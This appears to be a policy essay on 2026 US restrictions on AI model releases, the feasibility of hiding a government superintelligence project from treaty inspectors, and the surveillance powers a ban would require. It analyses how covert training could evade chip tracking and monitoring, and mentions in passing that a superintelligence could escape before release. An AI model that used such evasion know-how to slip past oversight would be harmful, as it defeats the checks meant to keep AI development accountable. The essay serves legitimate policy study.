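The administration may have had good reasons to act. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that strongly criticises the administration's handling of AI, accepts that the restrictions may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them. It objects mainly to how the government made the decision. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, similarly complains that officials relied on verbal evidence and reported no expert evaluation. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block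 unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the government intervened with Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, while they worked out how to test such systems. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June only about 20 companies received access.

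Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of participants. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved each company's participation, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the participants' names with the government. OpenAI also objected to the procedure becoming "the long-term default".

Officials knew about GPT-5.6 before the public did, since OpenAI had been previewing it with them for a month. It is less clear whether they could use it, because a preview can mean a demonstration or a test, and neither OpenAI nor the government described an agency using the model in its work. The 20 companies had the most obvious advantage over the public, but it lasted less than two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports a broad release on 9 July.

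OpenAI was legally free to refuse. But it had just watched the government force a competitor to withdraw its best models, so it had reason to think that refusing would harm it. Ball called the result an involuntary licensing system in *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), written on the day of the limited release, and said that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

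### The unpublished testing framework

The administration says it finished its "voluntary framework" for testing models on 1 August, but has described it only in general terms. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal offices on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The group also wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on.

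The framework was still secret in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, Conner (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether companies could still share their models with other governments. Outsiders also cannot check whether officials keep access that the public lacks. The June order allows up to 30 days of access, but any agreement on how agencies may use a model in that time, or what they may keep afterwards, would be in the secret documents.

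Conner's Center for American Progress article gives a hypothetical example of how officials could abuse this. Before an election, an administration could secretly name its own party's national committee a "trusted partner" and leave out the other party's. The government could do this without building or owning a model, because it would only have to decide who got one first.

### Ball's warning about classified testing

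Ball spoke to The Cognitive Revolution during the ban on Fable, before most of these details were known. He feared that the government would test models the public had never heard of against standards it could not disclose. Officials could then restrict some abilities, decide what to do with them, and keep both decisions secret. He thought this might lead to a government monopoly on advanced AI and "very scary outcomes from a civil liberties perspective", whoever was president.

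Ball also objected that secrecy leads to poor decisions. He thinks of a society as a vast number of people working on the same problem, each with some useful knowledge. By his account, about 20 people were designing the new system, and 15 of them knew little about AI. He didn't blame them for improvising, and he praised the NSA's technical skill, but he wanted Congress and the public involved.

In the same interview, Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a team on AI policy. This was a possible conflict of interest, since OpenAI benefits from releasing models without delay. But OpenAI did not review the interview before it came out, and Ball had already criticised the order when Trump signed it. He had also long argued that AI should stay in private hands. He compares government ownership of AI to government ownership of every bank, with the power to see and control all spending.

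The warning also differs from his 2025 argument, when he feared that a ban would require an authorised builder. In 2026 he described how officials might gain exclusive use of models that companies had built, even without a ban. The 30-day limit and the order's emphasis on voluntary cooperation are evidence against his warning, and both restricted models and GPT-5.6 soon reached the public. But the companies released them partly because they wanted paying customers. If the government became a large enough customer, a company might be content to sell its best model only to the government.

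### Whether a government that wants to win would use a ban

In September, Trump talked at the United Nations about winning superintelligence, which suggests that his government would want the technology if it could have it. The June order's reference to "global AI dominance" suggests the same. Military officers also have practical reasons to want the technology. Ball says that Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse intelligence, cut the teams needed for missile targeting from 2,000 people to 20.

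This is good evidence that the government has a motive to have advanced AI, but that motive gives it little reason to shut down the companies that make the technology. The government would do better to fund them, demand early access and perhaps take them over intact. This fits the administration's behaviour in 2026, when it restricted two companies for a few weeks and then let them sell their models again.

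A president who sincerely feared superintelligence might sign a ban, only to be succeeded by one determined to win a race to build it. If the law bound only companies, the new president could start a government project without asking Congress to change the law, although Congress would still have to fund the project. This would be harder after several years, because the research teams would have broken up, but the data centres and old models might still be there.

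A government might also take over because it came to believe the warnings about superintelligence. Mounk told Ball that refusing any private control of AI would make more sense for officials who thought superintelligence was close. Those officials could ban superintelligence for everyone or keep it for themselves.

### Why controls on release say little about a ban on building

The government's actions in 2026 all concerned finished models. Nobody ordered Anthropic or OpenAI to stop training, and the companies kept the models they had withdrawn or held back. Their staff could still use these models, except for the foreign employees whom the directive excluded at Anthropic. Ball expects the most important decisions about AI to concern this kind of internal use, including the use of AI to improve AI. Rules that apply only on release do not cover internal use. A superintelligence could also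 escape before its release.

Controls on release also tend to give officials privileged access. Someone has to examine a finished model before its release, and if a government agency does this, it gets the model before the public. Under a universal ban there would be no superintelligence to examine, so inspectors would look at chips and training runs instead. They might still receive copies of weaker models, as they could under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but this would give governments an advantage only in permitted AI.

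The events of 2026 are weak evidence that a universal ban would give superintelligence to the government, because no law barred the American government from building or holding the models involved and no foreign inspectors were monitoring it. The events are better evidence of how officials use discretion. The administration stretched export controls to cover a domestic product, acted within hours, and kept its testing rules secret. A critic can reasonably expect the administration to use any exemption in a ban just as freely.

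The quick return of the models is only limited reassurance. Anthropic and OpenAI pressed for it because they had customers waiting, and hundreds of millions of people had already had access to Fable. Under a companies-only ban, the public would never have used the banned system, and no company could lawfully offer it. If the government then built one, nobody would have a commercial reason to demand access.

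## Whether a government could build in secret

Under a universal ban, a government that wanted to build superintelligence would have to hide the work from other governments. Its own police and regulators might not report it, so foreigners would have to find it. Their chances of finding it depend mostly on how many chips the project needs, and that number is falling.

### What inspectors would look for

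Inspectors can count computer chips, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its limits in terms of computation. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²², and bars anyone from keeping more than 16 linked H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. The chip limit supports the limits on training because a cluster of 16 H100s would need years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

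Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. They assume that the cheats are well-funded states, which are much harder to catch than companies. They would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for hidden data centres, partly because these may be hard to detect. Inspectors would count the chips at the start, then use cameras and visits to make sure that none were removed.

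Tracking new chips looks feasible because so few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would follow each AI chip from fabrication to installation. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so the registers would be missing many chips from the start.

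Electricity use can reveal some of what the records miss. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the substations, power lines and waste heat of a large site. Inspectors could also visit other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to confirm that they are not hidden data centres. But a cluster of 16 chips would be hard to detect this way, because it draws only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

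Several of the methods in the draft work well against private citizens but badly against a state. Police can run sting operations against chip smugglers but are unlikely to run one against their own defence ministry. An intelligence agency could probably defeat software that reports a chip's location. Sales records are more useful, since even a classified programme has probably bought its chips from ordinary suppliers at some point.

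Inspectors must also check what the chips in declared data centres are doing. They could measure power use and network traffic, or repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results. Another option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so a slow connection can prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Most of these methods are not ready, and Scher and Thiergart expect the vast majority to need years of research. They argue, however, that physical access for inspectors can often make up for missing technology.

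Governments will be least willing to grant that access at military sites, where foreigners would most suspect a secret project. As a compromise, the draft treaty allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities. Scher and colleagues admit that this could damage the agreement if other countries thought it unfair or were unsure what was going on inside.

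People are another source of evidence. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, only some hundreds of whom are critical to the most advanced work. Investigators could interview these researchers and notice if many of them disappeared from public life. The draft would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation, let them report confidentially, and offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues consider these measures especially useful for projects inside military facilities, where foreign spies may learn little.

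If the evidence pointed to a particular site, a country could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, though it would have a say in who they were. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. The United States or China could probably still veto an inspection of its own sites.

### How long a secret training run would take

Training time is the number of operations divided by the speed of the cluster. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed in a standard 16-bit number format. Sixteen chips would then perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and take 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years, to reach 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips would take about three days.

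Scher and colleagues give shorter times, two years and 1.2 days, because they assume the chips use a faster, less precise number format and stay busy half the time. The table uses the slower speed.

| Chips | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 10 months |
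| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about a site with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The draft's schedule reflects these estimates, with inspectors monitoring the largest clusters from the first day, reaching those above 1,000 chips by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth, and taking two years to find the rest.

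A government that kept 1,000 chips hidden could therefore pass the treaty's main limit in a month. Verification at this level can't guarantee that nobody trains a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, but it has a much better chance of preventing a run of 10²⁶, which would occupy the same cluster for eight years. The treaty's safety depends on how far its limit is below the amount of computation that is dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit for this reason, but they stress that nobody knows where the danger begins.

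### What better algorithms do to the limits

That distance shrinks as algorithms improve. The draft treaty assumes a threefold gain in efficiency each year, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) later estimated a gain of about sixfold.

If progress cuts the number of operations needed to build a model sixfold each year, the number falls by a factor of 36 in two years. A model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 2.8 × 10²², and the 16 chips that had needed five years would finish in about 50 days. If the yearly cut is threefold, they would need about 200 days. In both cases the cluster would use no more electricity than before and would still be legal to keep outside a monitored site.

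The sixfold figure probably exaggerates what 16 chips could do. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, and some make small runs worse. A gain that companies measure on their biggest models may not carry over to a run dozens of times smaller.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, provide some direct evidence about very small runs. They combined publicly available training methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations. At that scale, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years, or slightly less than a doubling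 each year. At that rate, the 16 chips would still need about 17 months after two years of progress. However, Patel and Han tested only public methods and only the first stage of training, on runs far smaller than those a treaty would be concerned with.

Restricting chips would slow the threat but not stop it, so Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well, which is harder to verify. They expect intelligence agencies to notice a large effort with many researchers and chips, but a few people looking for a new approach on ordinary computers would be much less conspicuous. According to the findings on data, a government could also improve its models considerably by collecting and filtering text, which looks like many other kinds of office work.

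### What Anthropic's disclosure means for compute limits

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to figures from Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models were among the most capable in the world when they came out. Outsiders had generally assumed that such models needed more computation.

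A law that applies only above 10²⁶ operations, such as the testing bill by Hawley and Blumenthal, would have missed most of 2026's Claude models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same point about regulation in general, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic used to support 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation but has recommended 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the advice more credible.

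The draft treaty's limit is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶, so this problem affects it less. It would prohibit a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. But the disclosure does affect how easily a government could train a model in secret. If a leading model takes 10²⁶ operations, a cluster of 10,000 chips can train one in ten months. If it takes 10²⁵, 1,000 chips can do it in the same time, and inspectors might not find them.

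*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the figures "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that depend on verifying computation. Another user concluded that covert projects would be easier than people had thought. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the computing budgets of AI models, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He thinks that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, and guesses 3 × 10²⁶ for one of them. Even if efficiency improved another threefold, a copy of that model would still take about 10²⁶. Anthropic hasn't published figures for individual models, so nobody outside the company can check his guess.

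Some researchers would rather limit what models can do than how much computation they use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that this loss doesn't reflect the later stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A more basic problem for catching a secret project is that inspectors need the model to calculate its loss, whereas they can count chips and measure electricity without knowing what a government has trained.

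The draft treaty is also out of date in one respect: it concentrates on training because, in August 2025, running existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. But METR reported in November 2026 that AI's own research work probably explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so a government could now make progress by running the models it already had. Scher and colleagues concede that it is much harder to check what a finished model is doing than whether someone is training a new one. A ban that began today would need to monitor both training and the use of existing models.

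### What happened with biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped found the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it on an enormous scale. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian network of laboratories and factories that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, once its deputy head, put its staff at more than 30,000. Foreign governments had clues. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments had no right to inspect the plant.

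The best evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes and defected to Britain in 1989, about 15 years after the organisation was founded. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992. The case supports the draft treaty's emphasis on whistleblowers, but it also shows how long they can take to appear, even from a large organisation. Biopreparat's staff was about six times the number of researchers that Scher and colleagues count at the leading AI companies. However, Soviet scientists could not easily leave the country, and AI researchers who believed that their work might kill everyone would have a stronger reason to talk.

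The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague. Its members declared 97 production sites, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. Members also declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023.

Some members kept or made weapons they had not declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the inspectorate's investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, also in 2017. In March 2018, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence.

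The convention's members can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, and Scher and colleagues modelled their own version on this right. No member used it in the convention's first 25 years, even when several openly accused Syria of cheating. A government may hesitate to demand an inspection that could find nothing and prompt a demand for one in return. The right to demand an inspection is therefore weak evidence that anyone will use it against a powerful country.

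Chemical weapons inspectors did much better with factories and stockpiles than with small quantities of poison. A serious attempt at superintelligence is currently more like a factory, because it needs thousands of chips and megawatts of electricity, but if algorithms improve enough, it will become as hard to detect as a small quantity of poison. The world survived the attacks in Syria and Salisbury, and the chemical weapons treaty is still worth having, but supporters of a superintelligence ban believe that one successful violation could kill everyone.

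### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Even if a government expects to evade inspectors, it may hold back because a rival could wreck the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta.

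Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has cause to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would let the rival dominate everyone else. They therefore expect other states to act before the project is finished. Those states might begin by spying, then secretly interfere with the training, then openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply. If that failed, they could bomb the site or threaten other things that the rival valued. Hendrycks and colleagues think that this situation already exists and needs no treaty to create it, because sabotaging a large data centre is much easier than protecting one.

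They reject a voluntary moratorium because, they argue, armies want the abilities it would forbid, and without verification each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on. This is a good objection to a promise that nobody can check, but a much weaker one to the draft treaty, which provides for inspection and permits sabotage. Members may use cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy hardware as a last resort, as long as they publicly explain what they are attacking and what would make them stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, though it is hard to imagine a nuclear power keeping that promise after an attack on one of its military laboratories.

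Sabotage also depends on detection, since a state can't attack a project it doesn't know about. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. Scher and colleagues agree about the largest ones but are less sure about clusters of around 1,000 chips. If a leading model needs fewer chips than people assumed, both inspection and deterrence become less reliable.

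Another difficulty is knowing when to attack. Unlike a missile launch, a half-finished training run may look the same whether it will produce a better chatbot or something dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training are hard to predict, which they count as an advantage because it helps to disguise sabotage. But it also means that a rival could attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. They recommend that states agree in advance on what each side would do, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake. These precautions are sensible, but they require much of the cooperation that the plan was supposed to replace.

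The threat must also be believable. A leader might doubt that a rival would risk nuclear war to stop an AI project, and keep building. Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to make bombing unnecessary, but sabotage often only delays a determined state. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Iran kept enriching uranium, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

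A government that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its project better or move it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that even a rumour of such protection could alarm rivals, and suggest formal agreements not to build it. Deterrence is therefore more useful for enforcing a treaty than for replacing one. It works best against large, visible projects, which inspectors are also most likely to find.

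### What secrecy would cost

A government building in secret would have to work with far fewer chips than the companies use now. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, a hidden cluster of 10,000 would cost roughly $310 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, the hidden chips would cost less than 1% of the company's annual spending. Many governments could afford to spend a hundred times as much, but they could not easily hide the chips.

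With so few chips, the project would also discover less, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that show which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45. In this model, a secret project with as many researchers as a leading company but only 1% of its computing power would progress at about an eighth of the company's speed, since 0.01^0.45 is about 0.13. The true figure could be lower, because AI systems now do much of the research labour and need chips to run on. These exponents are only one set of assumptions, but in any model where experiments matter, a project that can't run many will progress more slowly.

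Building underground would be slower still. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that a project on the largest scale would cost several hundred billion dollars. Cooling it would be difficult, and adding many more chips later could be prohibitively difficult. Satellites might also detect the excavation.

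These drawbacks would cripple a government in a race against companies that were free to build. They matter less under a ban that everyone else is keeping, because a government with no competitors can work slowly. It would still have to avoid discovery, though, and a slow project gives other countries more time to find it.

Better algorithms could make a secret project much harder to catch by shortening the training run. Suppose that satellites, inspectors and informants together have a 10% chance of exposing a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips in any given year. This figure is invented, and Biopreparat is a reason not to set it too high. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take the cluster eight years, with about a 57% chance of discovery before it finished. If better algorithms cut the requirement to 10²⁵, the run would take ten months, and the government would have a better than 90% chance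 of finishing unnoticed. Nobody knows whether either amount of computation would be enough for superintelligence.

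## What powers enforcing a ban gives the state

Even if every government kept a universal ban and nobody built superintelligence, officials would still need powers to find and inspect computers and to punish people who broke the rules, and they could abuse those powers.

### The powers and the people they affect

The table lists the main powers that supporters of a ban have proposed. The first five come from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and the two penalties come from the bill by Sanders and Casar.

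| Power | What officials could do | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Registers of chips | Record the place, type and serial numbers of chips in every cluster above the 16-chip limit | Cloud companies, universities and some smaller firms |
| Inspection of data centres | Install cameras, measure power use, slow the chips down or order owners to switch them off | The same owners, and customers who rent their chips |
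| Approval of training runs | Read the code and data in advance, then refuse or pause the run | Anyone training a model with more than 10²² operations |
| Limits on research | Forbid people to publish, teach or fund some work on algorithms and chips | Researchers, universities and publishers |
| Monitoring of researchers | Interview them, track who employs them and place auditors in their organisations | Specialists in AI and neighbouring fields |
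| Prison | Seek sentences of up to 20 years | Individuals who break the ban, including recklessly |
| Dissolution | Close a company | Its owners, staff and customers |

The treaty lets each country set its own penalties, provided they are proportionate and strong enough to deter. Scher and colleagues think the penalties may need to be severe. In a footnote, they suggest that governments could treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

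Supporters of a ban expect most people not to notice its enforcement. The vast majority of AI chips are in relatively few facilities, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research their proposed treaty would restrict. But that group has no clear boundary, and each country's agency would also have to keep in touch with researchers in areas "adjacent" to the restricted ones. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main chip companies employ around a million, some of whom design the more efficient chips that the treaty would also restrict.

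Some of the powers would belong to foreign governments. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers from any member country. The researcher's home state may supervise the interview to prevent misconduct, but need not. A Chinese scientist who had fled to Canada might therefore face questions from the government she had escaped. The draft does not define which of the two countries would be her home state.

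Inspectors would also see all the data for any training run that needed approval, which could include medical and bank records. The draft protects this data better, requiring a log of who has looked at it and forbidding inspectors to take any of it away.

### A test for lawful force

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, accepts that a ban depends on force. He distinguishes lawful force from other violence because people in a well-run state can predict and avoid lawful force. They know that nobody will shoot them if they pay their taxes. He concedes that a predictable law can still be unjust. He wants the ban to draw its line "sharply and conservatively", well short of superintelligence, and to gather the chips for large AI systems in a limited number of supervised data centres.

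His distinction suggests judging any enforcement power by whether people can work out in advance how to stay within the law. The treaty's limit on training meets this test because a developer can calculate the number of operations before starting. Owners can count their chips just as easily. The boundary of restricted research is less clear, though researchers could ask the treaty's technical body for a ruling before they began.

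The Sanders–Casar bill is worse because it bans traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and experts disagree about which traits could. As Reason points out, people might argue over whether a model "greatly" accelerates AI research, but the bill also covers a model that simply automates it. The bill also bans possession, so the problem extends to people who have never trained a model. A student who downloaded a free model that was good at hacking could be breaking the law by keeping it.

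The penalties for recklessness are easier to defend. In American criminal law, a person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and ignore it, and a company that ignored signs that it was losing control of a model would deserve punishment. But the standard is dangerous when applied to a trait as vague as superintelligence, because a prosecutor could accuse a programmer of ignoring the risk that a new tool might one day contribute to it. Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year maximum sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but people who develop nuclear weapons know that they are doing so.

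Courts might strike down the vaguest parts of a ban, but the state could enforce them for years first. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected part of a sentencing law that covered any crime presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because neither citizens nor judges could tell what it meant. Congress had passed that wording in 1986, and judges had spent nearly thirty years using it to lengthen prison sentences.

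### Choosing whom to punish

When thousands of people are technically breaking a law, prosecutors have to choose whom to charge. A commenter raised this problem in response to *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* on the forum LessWrong. The commenter agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilante violence, but denied that states reliably provide it. They argued that many governments routinely make exceptions to their own rules, for instance through prosecutors' discretion, which makes their use of force capricious.

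Another reader described how someone with friends in government could use an old American secrecy law against AI. The law treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret, no matter how a person obtained it. The reader proposed training a model that could produce such information, then asking the Department of Energy to rule that the model was not secret. A refusal would cast doubt on whether anyone could lawfully share similar models. The reader meant this as a way to stop modern AI in general, but an official with a grudge could try the same thing against one company.

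Officials may be able to pressure a company without going to court. If the Pentagon had been able to dissolve Anthropic during their contract dispute, rather than only label it a supply chain risk, the company might have given in before the public heard of the disagreement. Officials could also apply pressure less visibly through delay, since the draft treaty lets inspectors withhold approval for a training run without having to give a reason.

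### Whether nuclear controls are a fair comparison

Supporters reply that governments already use such powers, especially over nuclear technology. The comparison works well for data centres. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American meat companies may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. Few people regard either arrangement as oppressive. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a small number of factories, so officials can control them without watching the general public.

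The comparison is weaker for ideas. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, a doctrine known as "born secret". The government tested the doctrine in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish Howard Morland's explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge stopped publication for about six months, and the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the doctrine violates the constitutional right to free speech.

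A court that accepted such a rule for bombs might still reject one for AI. The 1979 case concerned a single article about a weapon, whereas limits on publishing better training methods would affect a large field of science with many harmless uses. The draft treaty would also require governments to stop people from teaching or encouraging prohibited research, so a university lecturer could break the law in a seminar.

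Secrecy would also be much harder to enforce for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. In 1946 the most important nuclear knowledge was inside a government project, whereas AI researchers at companies and universities have already published much of what they know. But secrecy would matter more to a ban on superintelligence than it has to nuclear control, because someone who learns a better algorithm can try it on any suitable computer, while anyone who learned nuclear secrets still needed uranium or plutonium.

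Encryption is a closer comparison because it is also software. The American government classed strong encryption as a military item until 1996 and required a licence to export it, and Scher and colleagues cite these rules as a precedent. Critics of a ban could cite the same history. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him. His supporters exported the code in a printed book, which the rules did not cover. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

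The encryption rules delayed the use of strong encryption in commercial products sold abroad. A similar delay might be worth having under a ban on superintelligence, whose purpose is to gain time for safety research. But the encryption rules are a poor example of a control that stayed narrow and worked.

Governments could rely less on punishment. Scher and colleagues suggest governments begin with funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. In 1975, biologists at the Asilomar conference in California agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out some dangerous experiments with DNA. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre helped its nuclear scientists find peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills to other countries. A similar programme for AI researchers would be expensive, given their salaries, but it would reduce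 the temptation to break the ban and the need to watch them.

### From data centres to home computers

Whether enforcement would affect only large sites depends on how much computing power dangerous AI requires. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay for the campaign group ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour use OpenAI's GPT-2 to illustrate how quickly this can change. GPT-2, released in 2019, may have cost about $43,000 to train, and an equivalent model now costs around $73. The cost has fallen by a factor of almost 600 in about seven years, or roughly 2.5 times each year, partly because chips have improved as well as algorithms.

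Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the largest cluster that governments could safely ignore would shrink from 16 H100 chips to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and a fifth of one chip after four. A fifth of an H100 is roughly as fast as an expensive gaming graphics card. At the slower rate that Patel and Han measured on very small models, the limit would take about seven years to fall that far.

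Governments would then have to inspect people's homes or accept that someone might train a forbidden model there. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they consider it morally undesirable to try. They hope that restricting research will spare governments this choice. But if the research continued in secret or in a country outside the treaty, governments could put both researchers and ordinary computer owners under surveillance.

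Some supporters have proposed broader controls from the start. Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) called on governments to track every graphics processor sold, which would include those in gaming computers. The draft treaty is narrower and mostly leaves small numbers of chips alone.

Leahy and Alfour oppose a national ban on new data centres and want to monitor and regulate the precursors of superintelligence rather than prohibit them. But they define precursors broadly, as all the tools, techniques and resources critical to building superintelligence. They also complain that American AI companies publish important methods in research papers and lose employees to foreign competitors. A government that shared these concerns might want to control where researchers work as well as what they publish.

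AI now does a good deal of the research at Anthropic, so governments would also have to supervise how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues expect this to require more invasive methods. Officials might have to read what people asked a model to find out whether they were using it for forbidden research. Companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but a state that scanned them could also learn who was planning a protest.

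This weakens the argument that acting early would keep enforcement narrow. Even a ban that began now would probably need some of the powers that acting early was supposed to avoid, though waiting would make matters worse.

### What safeguards could prevent

A narrow statute would protect people from vague charges and make it harder for officials to single out their enemies. It could define the offence by the number of operations or chips and punish only people who knew they were over the limit. The draft treaty's presumption that anyone who breaks its limits is trying to build superintelligence is sensible between governments, but legislators should not copy it into criminal law, where prosecutors have to prove what a defendant intended. An efficient model can stay below a clear limit, so officials would regularly ask for wider powers, sometimes with good reason.

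Warrants would protect homes and private messages from searches based on a hunch, and they are compatible with international inspections. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required the government to get a criminal search warrant if an owner refused a challenge inspection. A judge could issue a warrant within the 24 hours that the draft AI treaty allows if the evidence was good enough. But the draft leaves searches to national law, so warrants would do little to protect people in countries without independent courts. Companies would also need a quick way to appeal when a training run is refused, since a small firm could go bankrupt waiting for a ruling.

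Courts are a poor safeguard if they work in secret. From 2006, a secret American court allowed the National Security Agency to collect the phone records of millions of Americans under section 215 of the Patriot Act. The section had an expiry date, but Congress renewed it more than once while most of the public did not know how the government was using it. Congress ended the bulk collection when the section next expired, in 2015, but only after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency, had revealed the programme in 2013.

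An agency enforcing a ban on superintelligence could publish how many searches it made, whom it prosecuted, how long it took to approve training runs and which exceptions it granted. It could do this without revealing where the army keeps its computers. This information would make favouritism easier to spot, though it would not show why officials made each decision.

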